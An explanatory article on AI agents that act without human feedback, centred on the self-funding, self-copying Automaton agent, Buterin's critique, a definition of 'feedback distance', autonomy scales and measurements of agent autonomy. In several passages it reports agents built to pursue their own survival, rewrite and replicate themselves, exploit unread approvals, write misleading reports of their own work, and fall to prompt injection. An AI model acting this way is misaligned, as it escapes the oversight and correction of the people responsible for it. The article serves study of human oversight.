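# AI agents acting without human feedback and the risk of irreversible harm

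## AI agents, feedback loops and the 2026 dispute over the Automaton

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, it can run code, send messages, spend money or change files on a server. In most agents, a simple program runs a language model in a loop. The program gives the model a description of the situation, the model produces an instruction such as "run this command", and the program carries it out and includes the result in the next description. A single request from a person can set off hundreds of these rounds. Agents now work this way for hours or days, and the longer nobody checks on them, the more they can do before anyone notices a mistake. Most mistakes take only some time to repair, but a few are irreversible. If an agent deletes the only copy of an archive, or sends money to a stranger who keeps it, nobody can undo the damage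 with a reasonable amount of effort or money.

People who build and study agents disagree about whether this danger could grow from lost files and money into a permanent loss of human control over AI. In February 2026 the disagreement surfaced in a short, blunt exchange on the social network X. Sigil Wen, the founder of the project Conway Research, announced an agent he had designed to need no human. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain network whose technology the agent uses to hold its money, told him this was wrong.

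### Where people stand in the loop

A feedback loop is a cycle in which the outcome of one action shapes the next. When a person takes part, the agent acts, the person observes what happened, and the person then corrects the agent or stops it. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*, an article for the crypto news outlet PANews, describes the loop in much these terms. Human feedback in this sense is any signal from a person that can change what an agent does next, whether an instruction, an approval, a correction or an order to stop. (The phrase has a separate meaning in machine learning, where it refers to training a model on people's ratings of its answers.)

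Suppose a company uses an agent to clear old files from a server. If the agent lists the files and waits for an employee to approve the list, there is a human in the loop. If it deletes files as it goes while an employee watches and can stop it, the human is on the loop. If the employee reads the log only afterwards, or never, the human is absent. These cases differ in the agent's autonomy, which is the degree to which its owner has set it up to decide and act without human direction. Autonomy is separate from capability, and the model may be the same in all three cases.

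An agent without human feedback still gets other kinds of feedback. A program that crashes returns an error message, and a failed purchase leaves the bank balance unchanged. The agent can use both to choose its next action. For the Automaton, the balance matters more than anything else.

### How the Automaton works

Wen announced the agent on 17 February 2026 as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", as quoted in CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. He called the internet he expected to follow, in which most users are AI agents, "Web 4.0".

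He built it because he thought AI lacked permission to act rather than intelligence. In an interview two days later, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he argued that models are already capable enough but still need a human for every step with consequences. Before a model can rent a server, buy a web domain or put a program online, a person has to hand over a password, log in or authorise a payment. The project's description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, likewise complains that the most intelligent system ever built "cannot buy a $5 server".

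A person starts the process. On the first run, they enter a name, the creator's address and a "genesis prompt", which is the initial instruction. The software then generates an Ethereum wallet and obtains a key that gives it access to paid computing services. A crypto wallet is essentially a secret number that controls funds on a blockchain. Whoever holds the number can spend the funds without a bank checking their identity. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that pay for and copy themselves, points out that an agent has no legal identity as a person and would have great trouble opening a bank account. This is why projects of this sort use cryptocurrency.

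From then on the Automaton runs a loop that Conway Research summarises as think, act, observe, repeat. At each turn the model receives its identity, its credit balance and the history so far, and chooses among tools that include a Linux command line, file access, domain registration and blockchain transactions. A scheduled process, the "heartbeat", checks the agent's health and credit even while the main loop sleeps. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, traces the popularity of the heartbeat to OpenClaw, an earlier agent program that woke at set intervals, looked for work and did it unprompted. The drawback, he notes, is that each heartbeat of such an agent costs money because it calls a paid model.

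Wen's answer is to let the agent buy servers and the use of models from Conway Cloud, the project's own marketplace. It pays with stablecoins, crypto tokens that track the price of an ordinary currency, and no human needs to open an account. The payments use a standard named x402, which Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) describes step by step. The agent's software requests a service, and the seller's server replies with an old but little-used web code, 402 ("payment required"). The software then signs a payment and repeats the request, and the server checks the payment and delivers the service.

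The agent has to earn the money it spends, and its behaviour changes as its balance falls. With a healthy balance, it uses a leading model and a fast heartbeat. When credit is low, it switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops non-essential tasks. In the critical state, it uses a model as little as it can and looks for any source of revenue. It stops when the balance reaches zero. Christopher observes that this makes survival the design goal, rather than completing a task as with an ordinary agent. He calls that goal somewhat concerning, given what some models have done to avoid being turned off.

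Unlike an ordinary agent with a budget, the Automaton can also modify and copy itself. It can edit its own source code while running, install new tools and change its heartbeat schedule. It keeps a description of itself in a file named SOUL.md, which it rewrites over time. If it does well, it can create a copy by renting a new server, putting money in a new wallet, writing the copy's genesis prompt and letting the copy run. Parent and copy can exchange messages, but the copy has its own wallet and must cover its own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes the same step in general form, in which the agent saves until its capital exceeds a replication budget and then buys the machine for its offspring.

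Conway Research built in some limits. Rate limits slow the self-editing, a log records every change, and certain files are closed to modification. Among these is a "constitution" of three laws, which every copy receives:

- Law I forbids harm to humans, whether physical, financial or psychological, and tells the agent not to act when it is unsure whether an action would do harm. It overrides everything else, survival included.
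- Law II requires the agent to earn its existence by creating real value, without spam or scams.
- Law III forbids deception but adds that the agent owes nothing to strangers. It may guard its reasoning and its prompt against manipulation.

The creator has full audit rights. COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis of the project, adds that the creator has no duty to intervene and that the audit covers logs of past events. Wu Shuo Blockchain asks for an outside audit, partly to find out whether the safeguards would withstand prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the agent will read.

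People still have a role in the design. A creator writes the first instruction, and the commands that Conway Research lists for creators show an agent's status, print its recent logs and add funds to its account. None of these commands lets a creator approve an action before it happens. In the terms above, a creator who watches the logs closely might count as on the loop, at least if they also control the machine and can turn it off, but one who does not watch is absent. Other people are involved as customers. According to the project's description, the agent's only legitimate way to keep running is "honest work that others voluntarily pay for", so a falling balance partly takes the place of human correction.

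It is hard to tell how well the early agents met that standard. Within days the project had more than 18,000 registered agents, by Nancy's count. Wen said in his interview that each $1,000 of server credits he loaded ran out within minutes, and that he had maxed out his own credit cards to keep up. He was vague about which ways of earning money worked, saying that agents, like human traders, do not advertise a profitable method. Denis Romanovskiy, an executive at the software company Softswiss whom Nancy cites, thought models were not yet robust enough in planning, memory and tool use to run reliably without supervision.

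### Buterin's reply

Buterin had held similar views since at least 2023, when FXStreet (2023) reported that he favoured brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine. He thought they would shorten the loop between a person and an AI from seconds to milliseconds, so that people could take part in each decision and would have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI. In January 2025, CryptoRank reports, he described AI "done wrong" as the creation of new, independent life forms that are intelligent and copy themselves. He described AI done right as "mecha suits for the human mind", a reference to the giant robots of Japanese fiction that have a human pilot inside. *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead* (Akolkar) reports that in August 2025 he argued that systems which allow more human input give safer and better results.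 In February 2026, Wen announced something very close to the self-replicating life Buterin had described.

Buterin began a post on 19 February 2026 with "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces the opening, and CryptoRank quotes more of the post. The short post combines several claims, which are worth separating because one could accept some and reject others.

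Buterin opens by claiming that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world. He did not define feedback distance, but it is roughly how far an agent's actions run ahead of any human signal that could correct them. He wrote that the effect today is that Wen is "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people" (slop is a common word for worthless AI output), and added that the approach was not even good at helping people have fun. Wu Shuo Blockchain's explanation is that an agent that must cover its own costs will tend towards whatever sells quickly and is hard to check, such as bulk content or marketing, and away from slow work with an uncertain reward.

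Buterin's warning about irreversible harm concerns what happens if people keep building agents like the Automaton while the models inside them improve. Once AI is powerful enough to be truly dangerous, he wrote, Wen's approach means "maximizing the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome". His warning does not imply that the Automaton of February 2026 could cause such an outcome, and even COAI Research, which is harsher on the project than Buterin was, thinks that current versions probably cannot do serious harm.

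A separate complaint concerns the word "sovereign", which Conway Research uses for its agents. The Automaton's intelligence comes from models that run on the servers of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies can refuse service or change the model, so in Buterin's view the agent is not sovereign. This mattered to him because Ethereum exists to spare its users from having to trust a central party, and he accused Wen of encouraging the belief that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored". EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that a wallet on a blockchain does not decentralise the model that controls it. Buterin's previous objection was that the agent is too free of people, while this one is that it still depends on certain companies. The two are compatible, but there is some tension between them,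 because the companies' power to cut the agent off is also, for now, a form of human control over it.

Finally, Buterin turned from the Automaton to AI progress in general. "The exponential will happen regardless of what any of us do," he wrote, meaning the accelerating growth in what AI can do. He concluded that the main task of the era is to "choose its direction, and avoid collapse into undesirable attractors", not to speed it up. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system drifts towards and then tends to stay in. He applied the same thought to his own field, writing that the "point of ethereum is to set us free", not to create something else that acts freely while people's circumstances stay the same or get worse.

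### The case for experimenting

Nader Dabit, formerly head of developer relations at the crypto company Eigen Labs, defended Wen. According to Nancy, he argued that crypto needs more experiments like this one, because too many people around Ethereum write papers, give talks and record podcasts without building anything new. He said the Automaton may well fail in the long run, and that if the idea is bad it should be left to die on its own, but that it had already prompted others to try building something similar and better. His argument is about how a field discovers what works, and does not directly answer the claim about powerful AI. It is strongest where a failed experiment does little harm to anyone outside it.

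Wen also made a safety argument. He conceded that agents might burn through their users' funds or game online platforms on a large scale, but he thought it better to build them in the open, where a community can watch how they develop, than to have them built in private. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, started from much the same premise as Buterin, that models will keep improving whatever anyone says. He concluded that telling people what not to build is futile, and that it is better to build and shape the platforms on which sovereign agents will run. Christopher took a middle position, wanting more such experiments but in controlled settings.

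Buterin's central phrase needs a definition before anyone can test his claim, since "distance" might mean hours, the number of actions, or how much damage an agent can do before a person can step in. The exchange also leaves open whether agents do more harm when people leave them alone for longer, whether human review comes early enough to prevent irreversible harm, and whether people can keep up with an agent that works faster than they can read. The warning about an irreversible anti-human outcome needs not only a record of accidents but also an explanation of how accidents, or agents that fund and copy themselves, could leave people permanently unable to regain control. Buterin's advice to choose a direction assumes that the exponential will happen regardless, and it may not be enough if people can slow the exponential down.

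## What feedback distance means

The phrase "feedback distance" has no agreed definition. Buterin used it in his February 2026 post and described its effects without defining it. EtherWorld took it to mean the length of the loop between human values and an AI's decisions, and added that a longer loop makes the AI more likely to pursue the wrong objective. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody could measure the length of such a loop. Loose terms are common in this field. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that researchers and companies do not share a definition of "AI agent".

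About five weeks later, Buterin came closer to explaining what he meant in a talk, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026). He asked for software that lets people "continuously express" what they want done differently while the AI is still working. He also wanted people to decide beforehand what an agent may do alone and when it needs a person's confirmation. He pointed out that if you give an agent your private key and tell it only to pay for your coffee, something on the internet might still trick it. Continuous correction brings human feedback closer, while restricting what an agent may do alone limits what can go wrong before that feedback comes.

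### Where the idea comes from

The worry is more than sixty years old. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), argued that people cannot always step in and change what a machine does just because they built it. Over a limited range of tasks, he wrote, machines act far faster than people. People may eventually understand everything a machine does, but they may not do so until it has finished, when their criticism is useless. He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can react to what they see and stop.

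He thought machines that learn made the problem worse. He pointed to checkers programs that adjusted their strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. The designer of such a program no longer follows many of the steps it takes to reach a move, which makes it harder to foresee a bad consequence in time to prevent it.

Wiener also saw that the power to act is not enough without timely information. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand up, because he gets no information from them about his body's position. Likewise, the owner of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late. Late information can be ruinous even when the process is slow. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt with a mountain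 of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

In 2023, Buterin hoped brain-computer interfaces could speed up the human half of the feedback loop. He expected that an AI with human feedback at each step of a decision would be less likely to act against human values. His everyday example was drawing software. Most image generators at the time took one instruction and did the rest themselves, but he preferred tools that let the artist and the AI improve a draft together in real time. Faster communication would solve only part of Wiener's problem, because the person still has to understand what they are looking at, and an interface may not speed that up much.

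Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, expressed a similar worry in biological terms. In a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that digital systems separated from people "don't have the feedback to maintain homeostasis", the process by which a living body keeps itself stable, for example by sweating when it gets too hot. Weyl added that such systems are not useful, because they are cut off from production and from human participation. Buterin made the same two complaints, danger and uselessness, in a post three months later. Weyl's example was Kaizen, a Japanese system from after the Second World War in which factory workers received carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which made them better at improving their own step. Kaizen illustrates what feedback from many people can do for an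 organisation, but it does not test the claim about AI.

### A definition in five parts

To apply the rough idea of an agent running ahead of human correction to real agents, one has to look at five things:

1. **Time:** how long the agent works between human signals.
2. **Actions:** how many actions it takes between them.
3. **Visibility:** how much of its conduct the person sees and understands.
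4. **Effect:** whether the signal can still change what happens.
5. **Voice:** whether the people affected, and not only the owner, can send signals at all.

This breakdown draws on Wiener and on recent research into human oversight. Buterin did not propose it and might not accept all of it.

Feedback distance is easiest to measure in time or number of actions, and the two can give very different results. A research agent might spend an hour on thirty steps, while a trading program places thousands of orders in a minute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that counted steps in 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before intervention.

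Visibility is harder to judge. When the agent that clears old files from a company's server reports "clean-up complete", the employee who receives the message does not learn which files are gone. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe two ways such reports mislead. A short summary can hide the decisive step, and the system that did the work may also write the explanation and vouch for the result. In an experiment that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, 36 participants oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while overlooking silent defects. They missed the defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed them.

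Even a well-informed person may be too late to prevent harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes an overseer's ability to act, which depends on authority, skill and grasp of events, from whether a workable intervention exists at that moment. For example, an engineer with full permissions cannot restore a deleted file that has no backup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs as usable evidence, enough time to study it, permission to step in and some way to alter the result, without which approval is largely a formality.

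Voice belongs in the definition because the person harmed is often not the agent's owner. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip. The company running the agent may have a complete log, while the passenger has no notice of what happened and no way to get it corrected. They examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see which safeguards each clearly described. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, 2 clearly described recovery after a mistake, and only 1 clearly described a way for people to contest an action. The difference is large, though they did not choose the documents to be representative, and a company may have a complaints procedure that it does not publish.

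Visibility and effect determine whether a signal counts as correction, time and actions measure the gap between signals that count, and voice determines whose signals to look for, so the five parts do not add up to a single number. Suppose the employee glances at the file-clearing agent's summary every hour and reads its full log every Friday. If only the log shows which files the agent deleted, the relevant gap is a week, not an hour. If the server keeps deleted files for thirty days, the employee can still restore them after reading the log on Friday. If the server erases them at once, even an employee who read the log every hour could save only the files the agent had not yet reached.

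An agent's feedback distance can also differ from one kind of action to another, so treating it as a single thing is a simplification. An agent may wait for a person's approval before every payment but edit files all night unobserved. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver's power to correct the car is different in each case.

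The driver cannot correct the emergency brake while it acts but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as "anticipatory" involvement if the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the settings. Under the five-part definition, a limit set in advance like this reduces the damage an agent can do between signals but does not bring the signals closer together. Feedback occurs when somebody looks at the results and changes the limit.

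### How it differs from capability, speed, task length and autonomy

An agent's feedback distance is separate from its capability, which is what it is able to do. The same model has a short feedback distance if it must consult a person before each action and a long one if it runs unattended all weekend. People decide how often to check an agent, though they may be tempted to check a more capable one less often.

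Speed matters because a faster agent takes more actions in the same interval. But a fast agent that stops and waits for a person can still have a short feedback distance, and Wiener's bottle factory had a long one at an ordinary industrial pace. Task length is also a poor guide, since somebody can check a month-long project every morning, while a ten-second task may include a payment that nobody can recover.

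Feedback distance is closest in meaning to autonomy, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Feedback distance depends on both the agent's design and what people do once it is running. If two owners run the same agent with the same settings, and one reads its questions while the other dismisses them without reading, the second owner's agent has the longer feedback distance. The two concepts also differ because the "user" in Feng and colleagues' definition can be another AI agent. An agent that constantly consults an AI supervisor therefore has low autonomy in their sense, even if no person has sent either of them a signal for days.

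### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and mentions the better-known levels for self-driving cars. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which describe the role left to the user.

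Feng and colleagues illustrate the five levels with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2, the user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3, the agent leads the project but asks the user which literature to examine more closely. At level 4, the agent consults the user only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for something consequential. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off switch.

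In July 2026, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil published *Separating Capability from Permission*, which rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and, separately, what an organisation allows it to do from A1 to A5. The agent's capability determines the highest level of permission it can be given. The organisation may choose a lower level after considering the risk, including whether it could reverse the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues compare this to an employee who is able to do a job but still needs a manager's approval.

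| Level | User's role, in Feng and colleagues | Allowed autonomy, in Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A1, "hands on": the agent does a single bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | A2, "instructions on": the agent advises and people carry out the advice |
| 3 | Consultant: gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads | A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, with approval, a way back or some mitigation |
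| 4 | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | A4, "mind on": the agent pursues a goal within fixed limits and nobody approves single steps |
| 5 | Observer: can read the log and switch the agent off | A5, "mind off": the agent makes and carries out decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

The rows do not match exactly. For instance, a level 2 agent works on its own share of a task, while an A2 agent takes no action.

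Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company runs with less autonomy than their capability would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate its capability C4, which is enough for A4, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. Its capability is C3, but the company allows it only to advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

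The ExxonMobil scale thus partly covers "effect", since A3 depends on whether people can reverse an action. Neither scale specifies time or the number of actions, so an A4 agent might run for ten minutes or for a week. Neither accounts for the people affected, unless they are the users. Baum and Laux object more fundamentally that such scales present every step as a little more machine authority. On an older ten-level scale, the computer at level 5 acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it in time. If the person does not respond, the computer waits at level 5 but acts at level 6. Baum and Laux call the person a gate at level 5 and a switch at level 6.

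### Hard cases

Suppose an agent makes thousands of trades in one minute while its owner is out of the room. Its feedback distance is short in time but long in actions. The number of actions matters more here, because the owner comes back to thousands of completed trades and can at best try to reverse them at current market prices. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe how a stream of small, low-stakes actions can add up to severe consequences. Reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and the overall pattern may become clear only after the harm. They conclude that people must set rules in advance, along with conditions under which the agent hands control back. For a trading agent, that might be a cap on losses, which makes the unwatched minute less dangerous but doesn't shorten the feedback distance in actions.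 An off switch may not help much here, since *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents that work at superhuman speed or do irreversible things.

An agent that works for a week in a sealed environment before a person reviews the result looks far from feedback when distance is measured by time or number of actions. Effect matters more in this case, because nothing the agent does reaches the outside world until the reviewer releases it, so every mistake can still be corrected. Baum and Laux likewise judge delayed review by whether the person can intervene before an output takes effect, not by how much time has passed. Feng and colleagues, who think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, also make an allowance for closed environments. This reasoning assumes that the environment stays sealed and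 that the reviewer can understand a week of work well enough to find its mistakes. If the reviewer cannot, the work should be treated as a full week without feedback once it is released.

A user who approves every request without reading it gives frequent signals, each before the action, and could stop the action by refusing. But the user doesn't see what the agent is about to do, like Wiener's patient with ataxia, who has working muscles but no information to guide them. In Baum and Laux's terms, this person is in the loop without being an overseer, and the feedback distance should be measured from the last request the user read. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent, meaning one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could exploit this habit to get risky actions approved.

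Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval requests produce fatigue and superficial consent, so more prompts would probably make matters worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, based on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Under the five-part definition, asking for fewer approvals could shorten the feedback distance if people then read the remaining requests.

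An owner who can watch the agent but not stop it has the opposite problem, which is closer to paralysis than to ataxia. The owner may see every action on a live screen but cannot affect what the agent does, so the watching doesn't count as feedback. This owner is worse off than the observer at level 5, who has an off switch. Watching still lets the owner warn other people or set up the next agent differently, but the feedback distance for the current agent keeps growing until the agent stops by itself or somebody else stops it.

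The last case is an Automaton, the self-funding agent that prompted Buterin's post, with paying human customers. Customers who leave reduce its balance, and a lower balance changes what it does, so their payments are human feedback in the ordinary sense and may arrive every few minutes. This feedback is limited mainly by voice and partly by visibility. Customers judge the product but see little of how the agent made or sold it. A person who receives its spam is not a customer and cannot lower its balance by objecting. Payment can also reward harm, because the victim of a scam pays as well. The Automaton's constitution forbids spam and scams, but a falling balance does not enforce that rule. Its feedback distance is therefore short for what sells but may be very long for whom it hurts. If most internet users became AI agents, as Wen expects, many of its customers would be agents too, and their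 payments would no longer be human feedback.

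## Measuring how long agents run without people

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* has some of the most detailed figures on how much people leave agents to work on their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the study on 18 February 2026, the day before Buterin's post. The data cover late 2025 to early 2026, and usage has changed quickly since then, so the figures describe only that winter.

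Anthropic used data from Claude Code, its own coding agent, and from its public API, through which other companies' software calls Claude. In Claude Code, it can follow a whole job from start to finish, but nearly all of that work is programming. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same job. It therefore took a random sample of 998,481 API tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and assessed each one separately.

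Anthropic timed the turns in Claude Code directly. Privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the data, so they had Claude judge less tangible things from context, such as how risky an action was or whether a person was involved. They checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could.

### Turns, approvals and interruptions

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic focused more on the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic's possible reasons for the fall include a doubling of the user base and people returning from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

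The doubling was limited to a very small share of use, since nearly every percentile below the 99th barely moved. Turn length is also an ambiguous measure of autonomy. A faster model, or an agent that divides work among subagents, can finish the same task in a shorter turn, so turns can get shorter while people delegate more.

A turn can be longer or shorter than the gap in human attention. The user may have read along for all 45 minutes, and the clock stops when Claude finishes, even if nobody looks at the result until the next morning. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses separate records from Claude Code, defines a turn as a run of interactions bounded by human input. This definition is closer to the time between human signals.

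Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people switching from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

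That is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged roughly five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

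An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment, but not that they caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to go on alone. Turns without an interruption are even harder to interpret, because they include turns that a user watched and was satisfied with as well as turns that nobody watched.

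Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### What a million single actions reveal

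In the API sample, Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard (such as restricted permissions), and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The figures for human involvement are upper bounds. Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. A transcript can contain the words of someone who isn't in charge of the agent, such as a user whose message the agent is moderating. The remaining 27% of calls, about 270,000, is therefore probably a low estimate of how many had no human involvement visible in the transcript.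 But some of Anthropic's customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see, so people may have checked some of those calls.

The share of calls with a human in the loop can also differ from the share of agents with one. If one supervised coding agent makes 900 calls and nine unsupervised email agents make 100 in total, 90% of the calls have a human in the loop but only 10% of the agents do. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with many steps, and nearly half of the sample was software engineering.

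Some of the calls were probably tests. Anthropic had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. One of the riskiest groups, hiding code in software to steal access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, and Anthropic believes many calls of this kind came from security evaluations. Heartbeat checks on a system's health (risk 1.1, autonomy 8.0) and cryptocurrency trading for profit (risk 2.2, autonomy 7.7) were closer to the Automaton's behavior. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

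Claude labelled 0.8% of the 998,481 calls as irreversible, or about 8,000. Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer, and many of the others may be no more serious. Because irreversible calls are so rare, small classification errors can greatly distort the count. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, nearly 5,000 of the 8,000 would be false cases. Claude may also have missed some irreversible calls, since a deletion is permanent only if there is no backup, and the context of a single call may not show whether there is one.

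A rate per call can also make long jobs look safer than they are. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 10 calls would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992¹⁰), and a job of 100 calls about a 55% chance. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in agents whose work is to send or publish things, so most long jobs would contain none and a few would contain many. Multiplying 8,000 by 27% would not reliably give the number of irreversible calls with no person involved, because people may watch irreversible actions more or less closely than others.

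### METR's time horizon

Anthropic compared its turn lengths with the best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, so that the predicted chance of success falls as the human time rises. The curve can be written as

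p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon, where the agent succeeds four times in five, is h × 4^(−1/b). If b were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. An agent running GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

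METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic contrasted with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. The five hours are a person's working time and the 42 minutes are the agent's, so the gap doesn't show that people were using only a seventh of what the model could do. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same task.

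The conditions also differ. METR's agents work alone on well-specified tasks with no consequences outside the test, while a turn in Claude Code ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user steps in. METR says the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

### Horizons for the models of 2026

The estimates have become much less precise as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test suite has few very long tasks, and that for many of these the time a human would need is a guess. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current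 tasks.

The choice of statistical method also matters more now. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is better established than any single model's horizon. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 196 days in January.

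Even in the trend, equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly harder for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

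By November 2026, METR was also relying on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of what Anthropic disclosed and the model's performance on one demanding task, speeding up the training of a small language model. Later that month, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

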